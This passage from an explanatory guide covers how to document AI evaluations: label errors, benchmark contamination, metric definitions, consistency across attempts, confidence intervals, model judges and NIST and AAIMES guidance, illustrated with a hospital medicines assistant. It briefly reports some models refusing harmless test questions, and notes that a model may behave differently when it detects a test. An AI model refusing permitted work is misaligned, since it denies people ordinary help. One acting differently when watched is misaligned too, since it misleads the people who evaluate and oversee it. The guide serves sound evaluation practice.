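The Home Office has bought a replacement program, which it says shows no significant differences between groups at suitable settings. It also points out that trained staff check every match. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, police inspectors found a year later that some investigators did not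 know that a match was a lead and not evidence, and that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Test sets also contain wrong answers. If 30 of the 500 answers in the hospital's key were wrong, an assistant that answered every question correctly would score 94%. An assistant that scored 96% must have matched at least ten of the wrong answers.

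Such error rates are realistic. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They used a program to flag doubtful labels, then showed flagged items to five online workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The true share may be higher, since nobody checked the items the program did not flag.

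A review of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, confirmed 2,916 label errors among 50,000 images. For about half of these, most of the workers checking the labels agreed on a different one. The rest were less clear. The workers saw both the original label and the suggested one in 597 images, saw neither in 293, and reached no majority on 598. A record should therefore include disagreement between labellers as well as the final label. If five pharmacists give three different answers to a dosing question, the assistant's "error" may be a reasonable opinion, or perhaps the hospital shouldn't trust any single answer to that question.

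Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models on the full ImageNet test, but did change it on the mislabelled images, where larger models had learned more of the systematic mistakes. They calculated that if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%, the small model ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Label errors are a modest problem when comparing models on ImageNet, but they could lead a company with messier data to buy the worse model.

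Careful checking reduces such errors without eliminating them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers used for about 18 months as a standard measure of their models. Each task describes a real fault in a public software project, and automatic tests check the model's repair. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

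That percentage applies to the 138 hard tasks, not to all 500. It equals 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Most of the flawed tests were too strict. One required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, so a model could repair the fault properly and still fail. Because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, the audit was well suited to finding tests that reject good repairs, but much less suited to finding tests that accept bad ones, since a model would appear to solve those tasks.

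Tests that are too strict make a model look weaker than it is. This can hide a risk, because OpenAI also uses measurements of coding ability to track potentially dangerous capabilities.

### Contamination

The same audit also found *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data. This has the opposite effect on scores, raising them because the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting that the description never clearly asked for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the setting was added in a later version of the software.

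OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and urged other developers to do the same. Flawed tests lowered scores and contamination raised them, so a score could look plausible and still be wrong.

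Evaluators can look for contamination in three ways, all of which depend on what the creators of the test set recorded or prepared.

- **Creation dates.** Developers often state when a model's training data ends, and questions written later cannot be in it. If the hospital assistant gets 98% of the older questions right and 85% of the newer ones, it may have seen the older ones before. The newer ones may also just be harder, for example because they concern recent medicines, so the comparison works best if the same people wrote both batches to the same plan. The age of the source material matters too. SWE-bench came out in 2023, but its tasks came from repairs that were already public.
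- **Held-back items.** The creators publish some of the questions and keep the rest private. A model that does much better on the published ones has probably seen them. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government AI institutes, recommends this check but notes that experts still disagree about how much to hold back. Developers can use published questions to generate similar training material, so holding back a few may not help much.
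- **Marker strings.** A marker string, also called a canary string, is a unique code that the creators put into every published copy of the test set. Developers can search for it and remove those files from their training data. If a model can complete the code from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. If it cannot, that proves little, because someone may have copied the questions to another website without the code.

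Contamination concerns what a model learned before the test. A model that can use the web may also find the answers during the test, regardless of when the questions were written.

### Privacy, and groups that nobody thought of

Group labels can harm the people they describe, because ethnicity, age and health are sensitive information and people in small groups are easy to identify. If a test file mentions one Spanish-speaking 14-year-old with a rare disease, readers can probably work out who she is without her name. NIST recommends breaking down results by race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region, but also tells organisations to obtain informed consent and respect the privacy of the people whose data they use.

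Evaluators can usually record which groups people belong to and still protect their privacy. The police face-search test used volunteers who consented to it and stated their own ethnicity, and the police force that collected the data separately stores the list linking their names to their photographs. Evaluators can also label the case instead of the person. For example, the language of a question reveals less about a patient than their ethnicity does, and it is closer to the cause of the assistant's errors. Evaluators can also keep individual labels private and publish only totals for each group, leaving out totals so small that they would identify someone.

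Dropping the labels altogether protects patients' privacy, but it leaves the hospital with no easy way to notice that the assistant keeps making the same mistakes in Spanish. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other US groups, calls for results by protected group wherever AI is used in areas such as housing, lending and health care. The Electronic Privacy Information Center signed it, so concern for privacy evidently doesn't rule out reporting results by group.

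A harder objection is that nobody can list a group they haven't thought of. No form would have included a field for chest drains before the radiologist noticed the pattern. But the images and the model's answers were still available, so the radiologist could notice the pattern and the researchers could add the label afterwards.

Software can help with the search. A model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups images with similar numbers. If one group has an unusually high error rate, someone checks its images for what they have in common. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A radiologist comparing the two groups would have a good chance of spotting the difference. On a collection of limb X-rays, however, the program failed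 to separate the kinds of case that the researchers already knew to be easy or hard.

Such failures may occur partly because developers train models to ignore irrelevant differences between images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes this as a paradox for clustering, since subtle differences in how a hospital takes its X-rays can cause errors yet barely show in the model's numbers. Researchers are still working on alternatives. For instance, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, a method for finding relevant groups when the usual labels are incomplete or missing.

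Automated searches also raise false alarms. Suppose an assistant has a true error rate of 4% on every kind of question, and a program examines 100 separate groups of 50 questions. About five of those groups will show an error rate of 10% or more by chance. Before acting on such a finding, evaluators should write new questions of the same kind and test the assistant again.

No program can find a group that has no cases in the test set. If every pneumothorax image in the collection had shown a drain, the model would have scored about 0.94, and only someone who read about where the images came from could have realised that patients awaiting treatment were missing.

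## Recording the metric: what the number means and how uncertain it is

A hospital can know exactly which 500 questions the evaluators asked and still misread the score of 96%. To get from "safe advice about medicines" to a percentage, the evaluators had to make six decisions, and the record should state all of them. In the running example they might be:

1. Construct (the property they want to measure): safe advice about medicines.
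2. Working definition: an answer is safe if it gives the right dose and every warning that should change what the nurse does.
3. Task: answer 500 written questions, once each.
4. Scoring rule: an answer is correct if its dose matches the answer key.
5. Aggregation: correct answers divided by 500.
6. Threshold: the hospital will use the assistant if it scores at least 95%.

Readers don't need to know anything about AI to see that the definition requires warnings but the scoring rule ignores them. Suppose a pharmacist rereads the 480 "correct" answers and finds that 35 lack a warning they needed. By the team's own definition, only 445 answers (89%) were safe, so the assistant fails the hospital's threshold. If the report gives only "accuracy: 96%", readers can't see this, because "accuracy" could reasonably describe either number.

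### Care costs and care needs

Social scientists have long had to measure constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' methods to software and argue that many of its harms come from a mismatch between a construct and what developers measured in its place.

One of their examples is software that US health systems use to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. They assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But a patient with poor access to care costs less than an equally sick patient with good access. Other researchers examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and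 that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

A model could predict costs perfectly and still have this fault, so a better accuracy score would not have exposed it. Someone who knew about unequal access to care might have noticed it if they had read the written statement "we use cost as a measure of need".

Jacobs and Wallach describe how to check a measurement's reliability and validity. *Reliability* means that repeating the measurement gives similar results. A program that rated New York teachers by their students' test results gave one experienced teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. *Validity* means that the measurement is right, and they divide it into seven aspects. Some of these are easy to turn into questions for the hospital. Does the test cover everything that "safe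 advice" includes? Do pharmacists who watch several assistants at work rank them in the same order as the test? Does the score partly reflect something irrelevant, such as the length of the answers? Do wards whose assistant scored higher report fewer medication errors?

The answer to the second question can mislead, since two measures can agree because they share a flaw. For example, two programs for predicting reoffending might both count arrests instead of crimes. Jacobs and Wallach also insist that validity is a matter of degree, so the record should contain the evidence for and against it rather than just a ticked box marked "valid".

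### How 445 benchmarks define what they measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often researchers write any of this down. Of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models. The team used a language model to narrow these to 522, from which 29 experts chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts then answered a long list of questions about each one.

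Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, though the reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", to be contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review also shows how a task can differ from its construct in ways that are easy to miss. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers. A medicines test could have the same flaw if its imaginary patients all weigh 10 or 20 kilograms.

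The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The count of articles with statistical tests is probably more reliable than the count of contested definitions, which takes more judgement. The review stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since applied two of the validity checks, convergent and discriminant validity, to 56 benchmarks.

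### Metrics that the team rejected

In its Playbook, NIST advises organisations to document how they selected their metrics, including those they considered but did not use. Rejected metrics are worth recording because they often point to a risk. Suppose the hospital's evaluators write, "We considered grading errors by severity and decided against it, because only one pharmacist was available." The risk manager then knows that someone thought severity mattered and that the obstacle was a few days of a pharmacist's time, which the hospital can pay for.

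As with preregistration, a dated list also makes it harder to pick a flattering metric after seeing the results.

The threshold should also distinguish between kinds of error. NIST suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for a system's performance, for example on the distribution of errors. A threshold of 95% alone allows 25 errors of any kind, and all of them could concern children. The hospital could instead allow 25 errors in total, with at most three about children and none dangerous.

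### One success in five tries, or five in a row

The fifth decision, aggregation, can change a score more than any other. Suppose an assistant answers a question correctly nine times out of ten. If it gets five tries and needs only one success, it fails only when all five are wrong, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999. If all five must be right, the chance is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. A developer could honestly report either score for the same assistant.

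The calculation changes when questions differ in difficulty. All three assistants in this table average 90% on a single try.

| Chance of a right answer | One try | At least one right in five | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 100% on half the questions, 80% on the other half | 90% | 99.98% | 66% |
| 100% on nine-tenths of the questions, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

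Evaluators can't calculate the last two columns from the average alone. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power underestimates consistency whenever some questions are harder than others, so evaluators have to run each question several times and keep each result.

The difference matters for managing risk. The third assistant always fails on the same questions, so the hospital can find out what they have in common and tell nurses not to ask about it. The first may be wrong about anything at any time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guide to automated testing, makes this point and reports on 14 models, each run five times on every task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. The comment calls these findings preliminary because they come from few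 benchmarks.

For a harmful behaviour, the figure that matters most is the chance that it occurs at least once in repeated attempts. If an assistant gives a stranger instructions for making a poison in 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting them, assuming the attempts are independent. A metric record should therefore state how many attempts the system had and whether one success or one failure decided the result.

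### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on tasks most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions. The Google researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

They used six runs to calculate the chance that four tries would all succeed. If *c* of the six answers are correct, this chance is the number of ways to choose four runs from the *c* correct ones, divided by 15, the number of ways to choose any four of the six. A model that is right in five of six runs scores 83% for one try and 100% for at least one success in four tries, but only 33% (5/15) for success in all four.

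The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in total, the five averaged 86%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The stricter measure also widened the gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

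The models showed both kinds of failure in the table above. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions that it got right in only some runs. A model that failed one version of a question did not usually fail the other three. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 93.8% for getting a single question right four times. If its failures on the four versions were independent, it would get whole families right 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the time, and the actual figure was 80.5%. If it lacked some ability that a family required, the two figures would be much further apart.

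The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier panel got it wrong at least once. This makes the test harder for models than ordinary use, so the 86% doesn't estimate how these models do on everyday questions. The people who tried the original version of each question, without a calculator, got 90.8% right, but nobody asked them to repeat it, so the researchers also can't say that people are more consistent than the models.

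The paper documents a disputed scoring rule well. Some models refused harmless questions, and the researchers counted refusals as failures. They also published a second column of scores that counts refusals, cut-off answers and technical errors as correct, which readers who disagree with the rule can use instead. In that column, Claude Opus 5.5 rises from 63.0% to 67.4%, and three pairs of adjacent models swap places in the ranking.

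### A score of 83 out of 100

An overall score needs a confidence interval just as a group's error rate does. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly has an interval of about 79% to 92%, so the buyer has little reason to think the second model is better.

Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, though. If both models answered the same 100 questions, it is better to compare them question by question, which requires a record of the individual results. The evidence for the second model would be strongest if it correctly answered every question the first did, plus four more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the same model one time in eight.

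For the hospital's 480 out of 500, the interval is about 94% to 97%. It covers only the uncertainty from which questions happened to be sampled. It would be no wider if the answer key were full of mistakes or the scoring rule ignored warnings, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the score measures the construct well.

### No dangerous answers in 500

Suppose a pharmacist reads all 500 answers and finds none that could seriously harm a patient. As with zero errors in 50 Spanish questions, the true rate may still be above zero. If it were 0.6%, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in 500 would be 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. Rates up to roughly 0.6% are therefore still plausible. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a single event, the upper 95% limit on the event's rate is about 3/*n*. (A two-sided interval, like those above, would put the limit slightly higher, at 0.7%.)

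At a rate of 0.6%, 100,000 uses would produce 600 dangerous answers, and a large hospital group might reach that many uses within months. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but this test can't show that. To bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000, the evaluators would need about 30,000 questions without a dangerous answer.

The rule also rests on assumptions that the record should let a reader check:

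- The questions are independent. If the 500 consist of 100 questions in five wordings each, and the assistant tends to get all five right or all five wrong, they may be worth little more than 100 trials. The limit would then be about 3%.
- The questions are a fair sample of what staff will ask. Two pharmacists chose most of the questions in the example, so the limit really applies to the kind of question that occurs to a pharmacist.
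- The pharmacist recognised every dangerous answer. If they would have caught only 80% of them, the limit rises to 0.75%.
- The assistant and the way people use it stay the same.

The same caution applies to perfect scores. Most models in Humanity's First Exam solved at least one question in all 136 families, and Kelly and colleagues reported this as 100%, with an interval with a lower bound of 97.3%.

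### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

Evaluators often report an interval without saying which quantity it describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all similar questions.

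If the hospital assistant gave the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 96%, but its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, at about 94% to 97%. If its answers vary, running the same 500 questions again makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy more precise. It improves the estimate of generalized accuracy only up to a point, because that estimate also depends on having enough different questions. The hospital cares about generalized accuracy because nurses will ask questions that aren't in the test.

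To estimate generalized accuracy, the authors recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In outline, it gives each AI system an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and connects them to the probability *p* of a correct answer:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

A system with an ability of 2.2 has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, where *d* is 0, and a 55% chance where *d* is 2. The statistician treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions, estimates how much they vary, and then estimates the system's average performance across that population. Because each question has its own difficulty in the model, the statistician doesn't count repeated answers to the same question as independent evidence. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026)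 uses this type of model for the same reason.

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The usual formula, which divides the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula was valid for generalized accuracy, but the mixed model gave similar estimates with narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a case, a developer can truthfully say that its model did better on the benchmark, but a buyer has no good evidence that it will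 do better on new questions.

The mixed model can also distinguish consistent failures from erratic ones. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or wrong, with performance varying more from question to question, whereas they were more likely to give different answers to the same question about an argument. The estimated question difficulties can also expose problems with the test set. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

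This extra precision comes from extra assumptions, for instance about how difficulties are distributed, and the authors want evaluators to disclose them. The interval also applies only to "questions like these." If nurses dictate fragments and the test consists of full sentences, the interval doesn't apply to the fragments, because they don't belong to the population that the model describes.

### When a model marks the answers

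Many tasks have no answer key that a simple program can apply, so evaluators use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The judge also makes mistakes, and these don't cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes them with two numbers: *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *specificity*, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects.

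Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If the assistant is really right 96% of the time, the judge will accept 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 87.6% of its answers. If the assistant is right only half the time, the judge will accept 60%. So this judge makes good systems look worse and bad ones look better, with the crossover at 75%. Evaluators who know both numbers can undo the damage:

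true accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first case this gives (0.876 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.96. People have to mark a sample of the answers to learn the two numbers, and the size of that sample limits the precision of the result. In one example with a judge like this, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-marked answers to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with unlimited test questions.

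The team should record the judge's specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, as well as how often it agrees with people. A judge that accepts everything would agree with the pharmacist on 96% of the hospital assistant's answers but catch none of the 20 errors. If a better judge rejected 16 of the 20, its specificity would be 80%, but the interval would run from about 58% to 92% because the sample is so small. The team should therefore collect more wrong answers before relying on the judge.

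Correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison between models less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points better, but two different judges scored it about 12 points behind. After a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models, Gemma 3 was 33 points behind using one judge's scores and 22 using the other's. Both judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both models. Fiedler therefore recommends that evaluators report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model they compare, and make weaker claims when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models.

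The record of a model judge should thus include:

- the judge's exact version and settings, since a new version may mark differently;
- the full prompt and rubric, including what to do with refusals and partly correct answers;
- how many answers people marked, who they were, and how the team chose the answers;
- sensitivity and specificity for each system under test, with intervals;
- whether the published score is raw or corrected, and if corrected, by which method.

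Kelly and colleagues provide much of this. They name their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its settings, print its instructions, and acknowledge that a Google model might favour other Google models. They also had Claude Fable 5.2 review a sample of the answers that the judge had marked wrong, and it found about 3% of them possibly correct or defensible. They report no similar review of the answers that the judge accepted, so their check can't find wrong answers that were marked correct, such as a wrong dose, which for a hospital is the more dangerous mistake.

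## Recording the procedure: settings, tools and changes made along the way

The evaluators who gave the hospital assistant 96% tested it with a short *system prompt* they wrote themselves instead of the hospital's own. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a language model receives before each conversation. On the wards, the hospital gives the assistant a page of rules, one of which limits every answer to two sentences so that nurses can read it quickly.

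A two-sentence answer has room for a dose but often not for the warnings. Suppose a pharmacist reruns the 500 questions with the hospital's prompt. The assistant still gives the right dose 480 times, but 120 of those answers lack a necessary warning, up from 35. The share of answers that meet the team's definition of safe falls from 89% to 72%.

If the evaluators wrote "system prompt: ours, not the hospital's" and attached the text, anyone who knows about the two-sentence limit can see the problem without rerunning the test. If they published only their own prompt, a second team could repeat the test, get 96% again and take this as confirmation. A record of the procedure therefore has to let others repeat the test and see how it differs from real use. Seeing the differences is usually more important for managing risk.

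### Settings that change the result

The table lists what the team should write down, with examples of how an unrecorded choice could mislead the hospital in either direction.

| What to record | The risk looks smaller if | The risk looks larger if |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, provider and test dates | The wards use a cheaper, less precise copy of the model | The team happened to test a faulty copy |
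| Full system prompt | The hospital's prompt cuts off warnings | The hospital's prompt tells the assistant to check a reference work first |
| Sampling settings | The team chose the least random setting and the wards use a more random one | The team used the more random setting |
| Reasoning effort | The team paid for high effort and the hospital pays for low | The team saved money with low effort |
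| Scaffold, tools, budget and stopping rule | The assistant had a drug database that the wards lack | The wards have a dose calculator that the test lacked |
| Network access | The assistant found the test answers online | The assistant could not reach a website it uses on the wards |
| Safeguards on or off | Filters were on in the test and are off in the hospital's version | The team turned off filters that are always on in the hospital |
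| Number of attempts | The team kept the best of five answers, and a nurse gets one | One bad answer in five counted as a failure |
| Version of the test code | A bug marks blank answers as correct | A bug cuts off long answers |
| Failed and discarded runs | The team dropped runs that crashed, mostly on patients with many medicines | The team's own connection failed, and it counted missing answers as wrong |

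*Sampling settings* control how randomly a model picks each next word. The best known is temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely word. *Reasoning effort* controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools and prompts and runs it in a loop, so that it can, for example, search a drug database, read the result and search again.

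The hospital is mainly worried that its assistant is too weak, but a government that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid is worried that the model is too capable. Many of the entries therefore switch columns for the government. For example, low reasoning effort makes the hospital assistant look more dangerous than it is, but it makes a model's hacking ability look less dangerous. An evaluator who describes the settings only as "conservative" therefore doesn't tell either reader whether they overstate or understate the risk.

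A single setting can have a large effect. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of police face searches, lowering the match threshold from 0.85 to 0.8 made false matches about eight times as common for Black women. The Home Office's summary left out this setting.

The time, computing or number of attempts allowed can similarly affect a language model's results. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI systems that do scientific work, notes that resources and repeated attempts shape the results. One of its examples is RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts at stated time budgets. A claim that an agent beat the experts means little without the time budget, because the experts may have needed only another hour.

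### The three stages of NIST AI 800-2

NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, so the details may still change.

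**In stage one, evaluators define the objective and select benchmarks.** They write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They also record whether each benchmark measures the thing itself or a proxy, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, a trade-press summary (Smith, 2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance tried out the draft on language models that recommend houses to buyers, and concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at this stage. Even a well-run test with every setting recorded can miss that a model steers buyers towards different areas by race if nobody set out to measure it.

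For the second stage, implementing and running the test, NIST asks evaluators to design a procedure with several goals in mind. They should consider whether results are comparable between models, whether the test resembles real use, what it costs, and whether it brings out the model's best performance. These goals can conflict. A prompt that gets the best out of a model may be nothing like the one a hospital uses, and using the same prompt for two models may favour one of them.

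The draft treats the number of attempts per question as a setting to choose and document. For agents, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) also lists the scaffold, the limits on tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), time and cost, and the conditions for ending an open-ended task. Smith reports that NIST considers internet access an especially important choice, because a model may look up the answers.

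The draft also discusses *sensitivity analysis*, in which evaluators change a setting and see how much the result changes. The wording of requests is worth varying in this way. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone reworded a request. They recommend routinely testing reworded requests.

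An automatic scorer can also miss faults in the procedure. In its housing test, NFHA found failures in its prompt templates, the fixed text into which software inserts each case, only because people checked the raw data by hand. A reader who sees only the intended template cannot find such a fault, so the record should include at least a few complete prompts exactly as the model received them.

In the third stage, analysis and reporting, evaluators state how uncertain the result is, share details of the test and limit their claims to what it supports. NIST warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the format of the prompt or the conditions of the task. For example, the 94% to 97% interval around the hospital's score does not account for the two-sentence limit.

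The Box Commons, which argues for independent certification of AI agents, complains that the draft treats evaluation as a single event and gives no guidance on when to repeat it. The criticism is fair, and a good procedure record partly addresses it. If the hospital knows which model version, prompt and tools the evaluators used, it can decide in advance to retest when any of them changes.

The same applies to a model judge, which its provider may withdraw. NFHA calls this a significant operational challenge and recommends that evaluators have a written plan for replacing the judge. It is safest to make the switch while the old judge still works, because the team can then have both judges mark the same answers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) traces disagreements between tests of harmful behaviour to the measurement choices behind them. It also concludes that judges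 may need regular recalibration, and recommends versioning procedures and running sensitivity analyses for any claim that depends on the configuration.

### The July 2026 international guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network), whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, publishes *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests. The guide openly builds on NIST's draft. NIST (2026) also reports that members of the network met with industry in San Diego in December 2025, and that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of NIST's own efforts. Agreement between the two guides is therefore weaker evidence than if two groups had reached the same conclusions separately.

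The network guides evaluators through defining the objective, choosing a test, designing the procedure, adjusting it, writing the code, running the test and looking for faults, in that order. It specifies what to save at each step in more detail than the published summaries of NIST's draft do.

Evaluators should always score every model in a comparison the same way. The prompts and settings used to produce the answers may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities. The record should state which aim the team had. For example, a hospital wants to know how an assistant performs with the hospital's own prompt, while a government worried about misuse wants to know what a determined user could get out of it.

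On settings, the network adds some useful warnings:

- Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how providers process requests in batches. A second team with identical settings may get a slightly different score, so the first team should run each question several times and report the spread.
- Two providers can serve the same model with different abilities. One may accept shorter documents, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory (*quantisation*). Evaluators should try a few questions first and investigate if the results are far from published scores.
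- Evaluators should record whether safeguards were on and why. If they tried to get around the safeguards, they should record the methods and how well these worked.
- A model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that it is taking a test. A model that never mentions a test may still have noticed one, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure this.

Keeping the exact prompts may also help a later reader recognise a clue that the evaluators missed, such as a patient called "Test Patient 17".

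### Exploration, tuning and the final test

*Elicitation* means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. Without enough elicitation, a capable model can look harmless because it misunderstood the instructions. But if evaluators adjust the prompt on the same questions they use for the final score, they can make the model look better than it is.

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt would get 90% of new questions right. Some will do better than others on these 100 by luck, and if their errors are independent, the best will typically score about 95%. The team picks that prompt and reports 95%, but the prompt will still get only 90% of new questions right.

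The AAIMES Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploration set of perhaps two to five questions, which evaluators read closely to get a feel for how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, on which they compare prompts and settings;
- a final evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they leave alone until they have finished tuning.

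Evaluators should also write down how they assigned questions to each set. If all the questions about children went into the tuning set, the final score doesn't reflect any of them, even though the test as a whole included them.

The percentages may suit a team that wants to find the best prompt, but they are poor for finding rare dangers. The hospital's evaluators had 600 questions, tuned on 100 and kept 500 for the final test. An 80/20 split would have left only 120. If none of the final answers was dangerous, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers at 2.5% with 120 questions, compared with 0.6% with 500. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. A team with thousands of questions does not need to use most of them for tuning.

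### Why each round needs a reason and an effect

The network wants evaluators to log what they changed in every round of elicitation, why they changed it, and how the change affected results. The hospital's evaluators might have written the following about their 100 tuning questions.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Reason | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Starting point | 81 |
| 2 | Asked for every dose in milligrams | The scoring program could not read "half a tablet" | 89 |
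| 3 | Removed "if unsure, refer the nurse to a pharmacist" | Eight answers were referrals, which count as wrong | 96 |

The reasons show that round 2 repaired a fault in the test, whereas round 3 made the assistant less cautious. The scores alone suggest steady improvement. After round 2, the assistant gave 89 right answers, eight referrals and three wrong doses. In round 3, without the instruction to refer, it guessed on those eight questions and got seven right, so the score rose by seven points and the number of wrong doses rose from three to four. A pharmacist would probably prefer the prompt from round 2, but someone who saw only the final prompt would not know that the earlier one existed.

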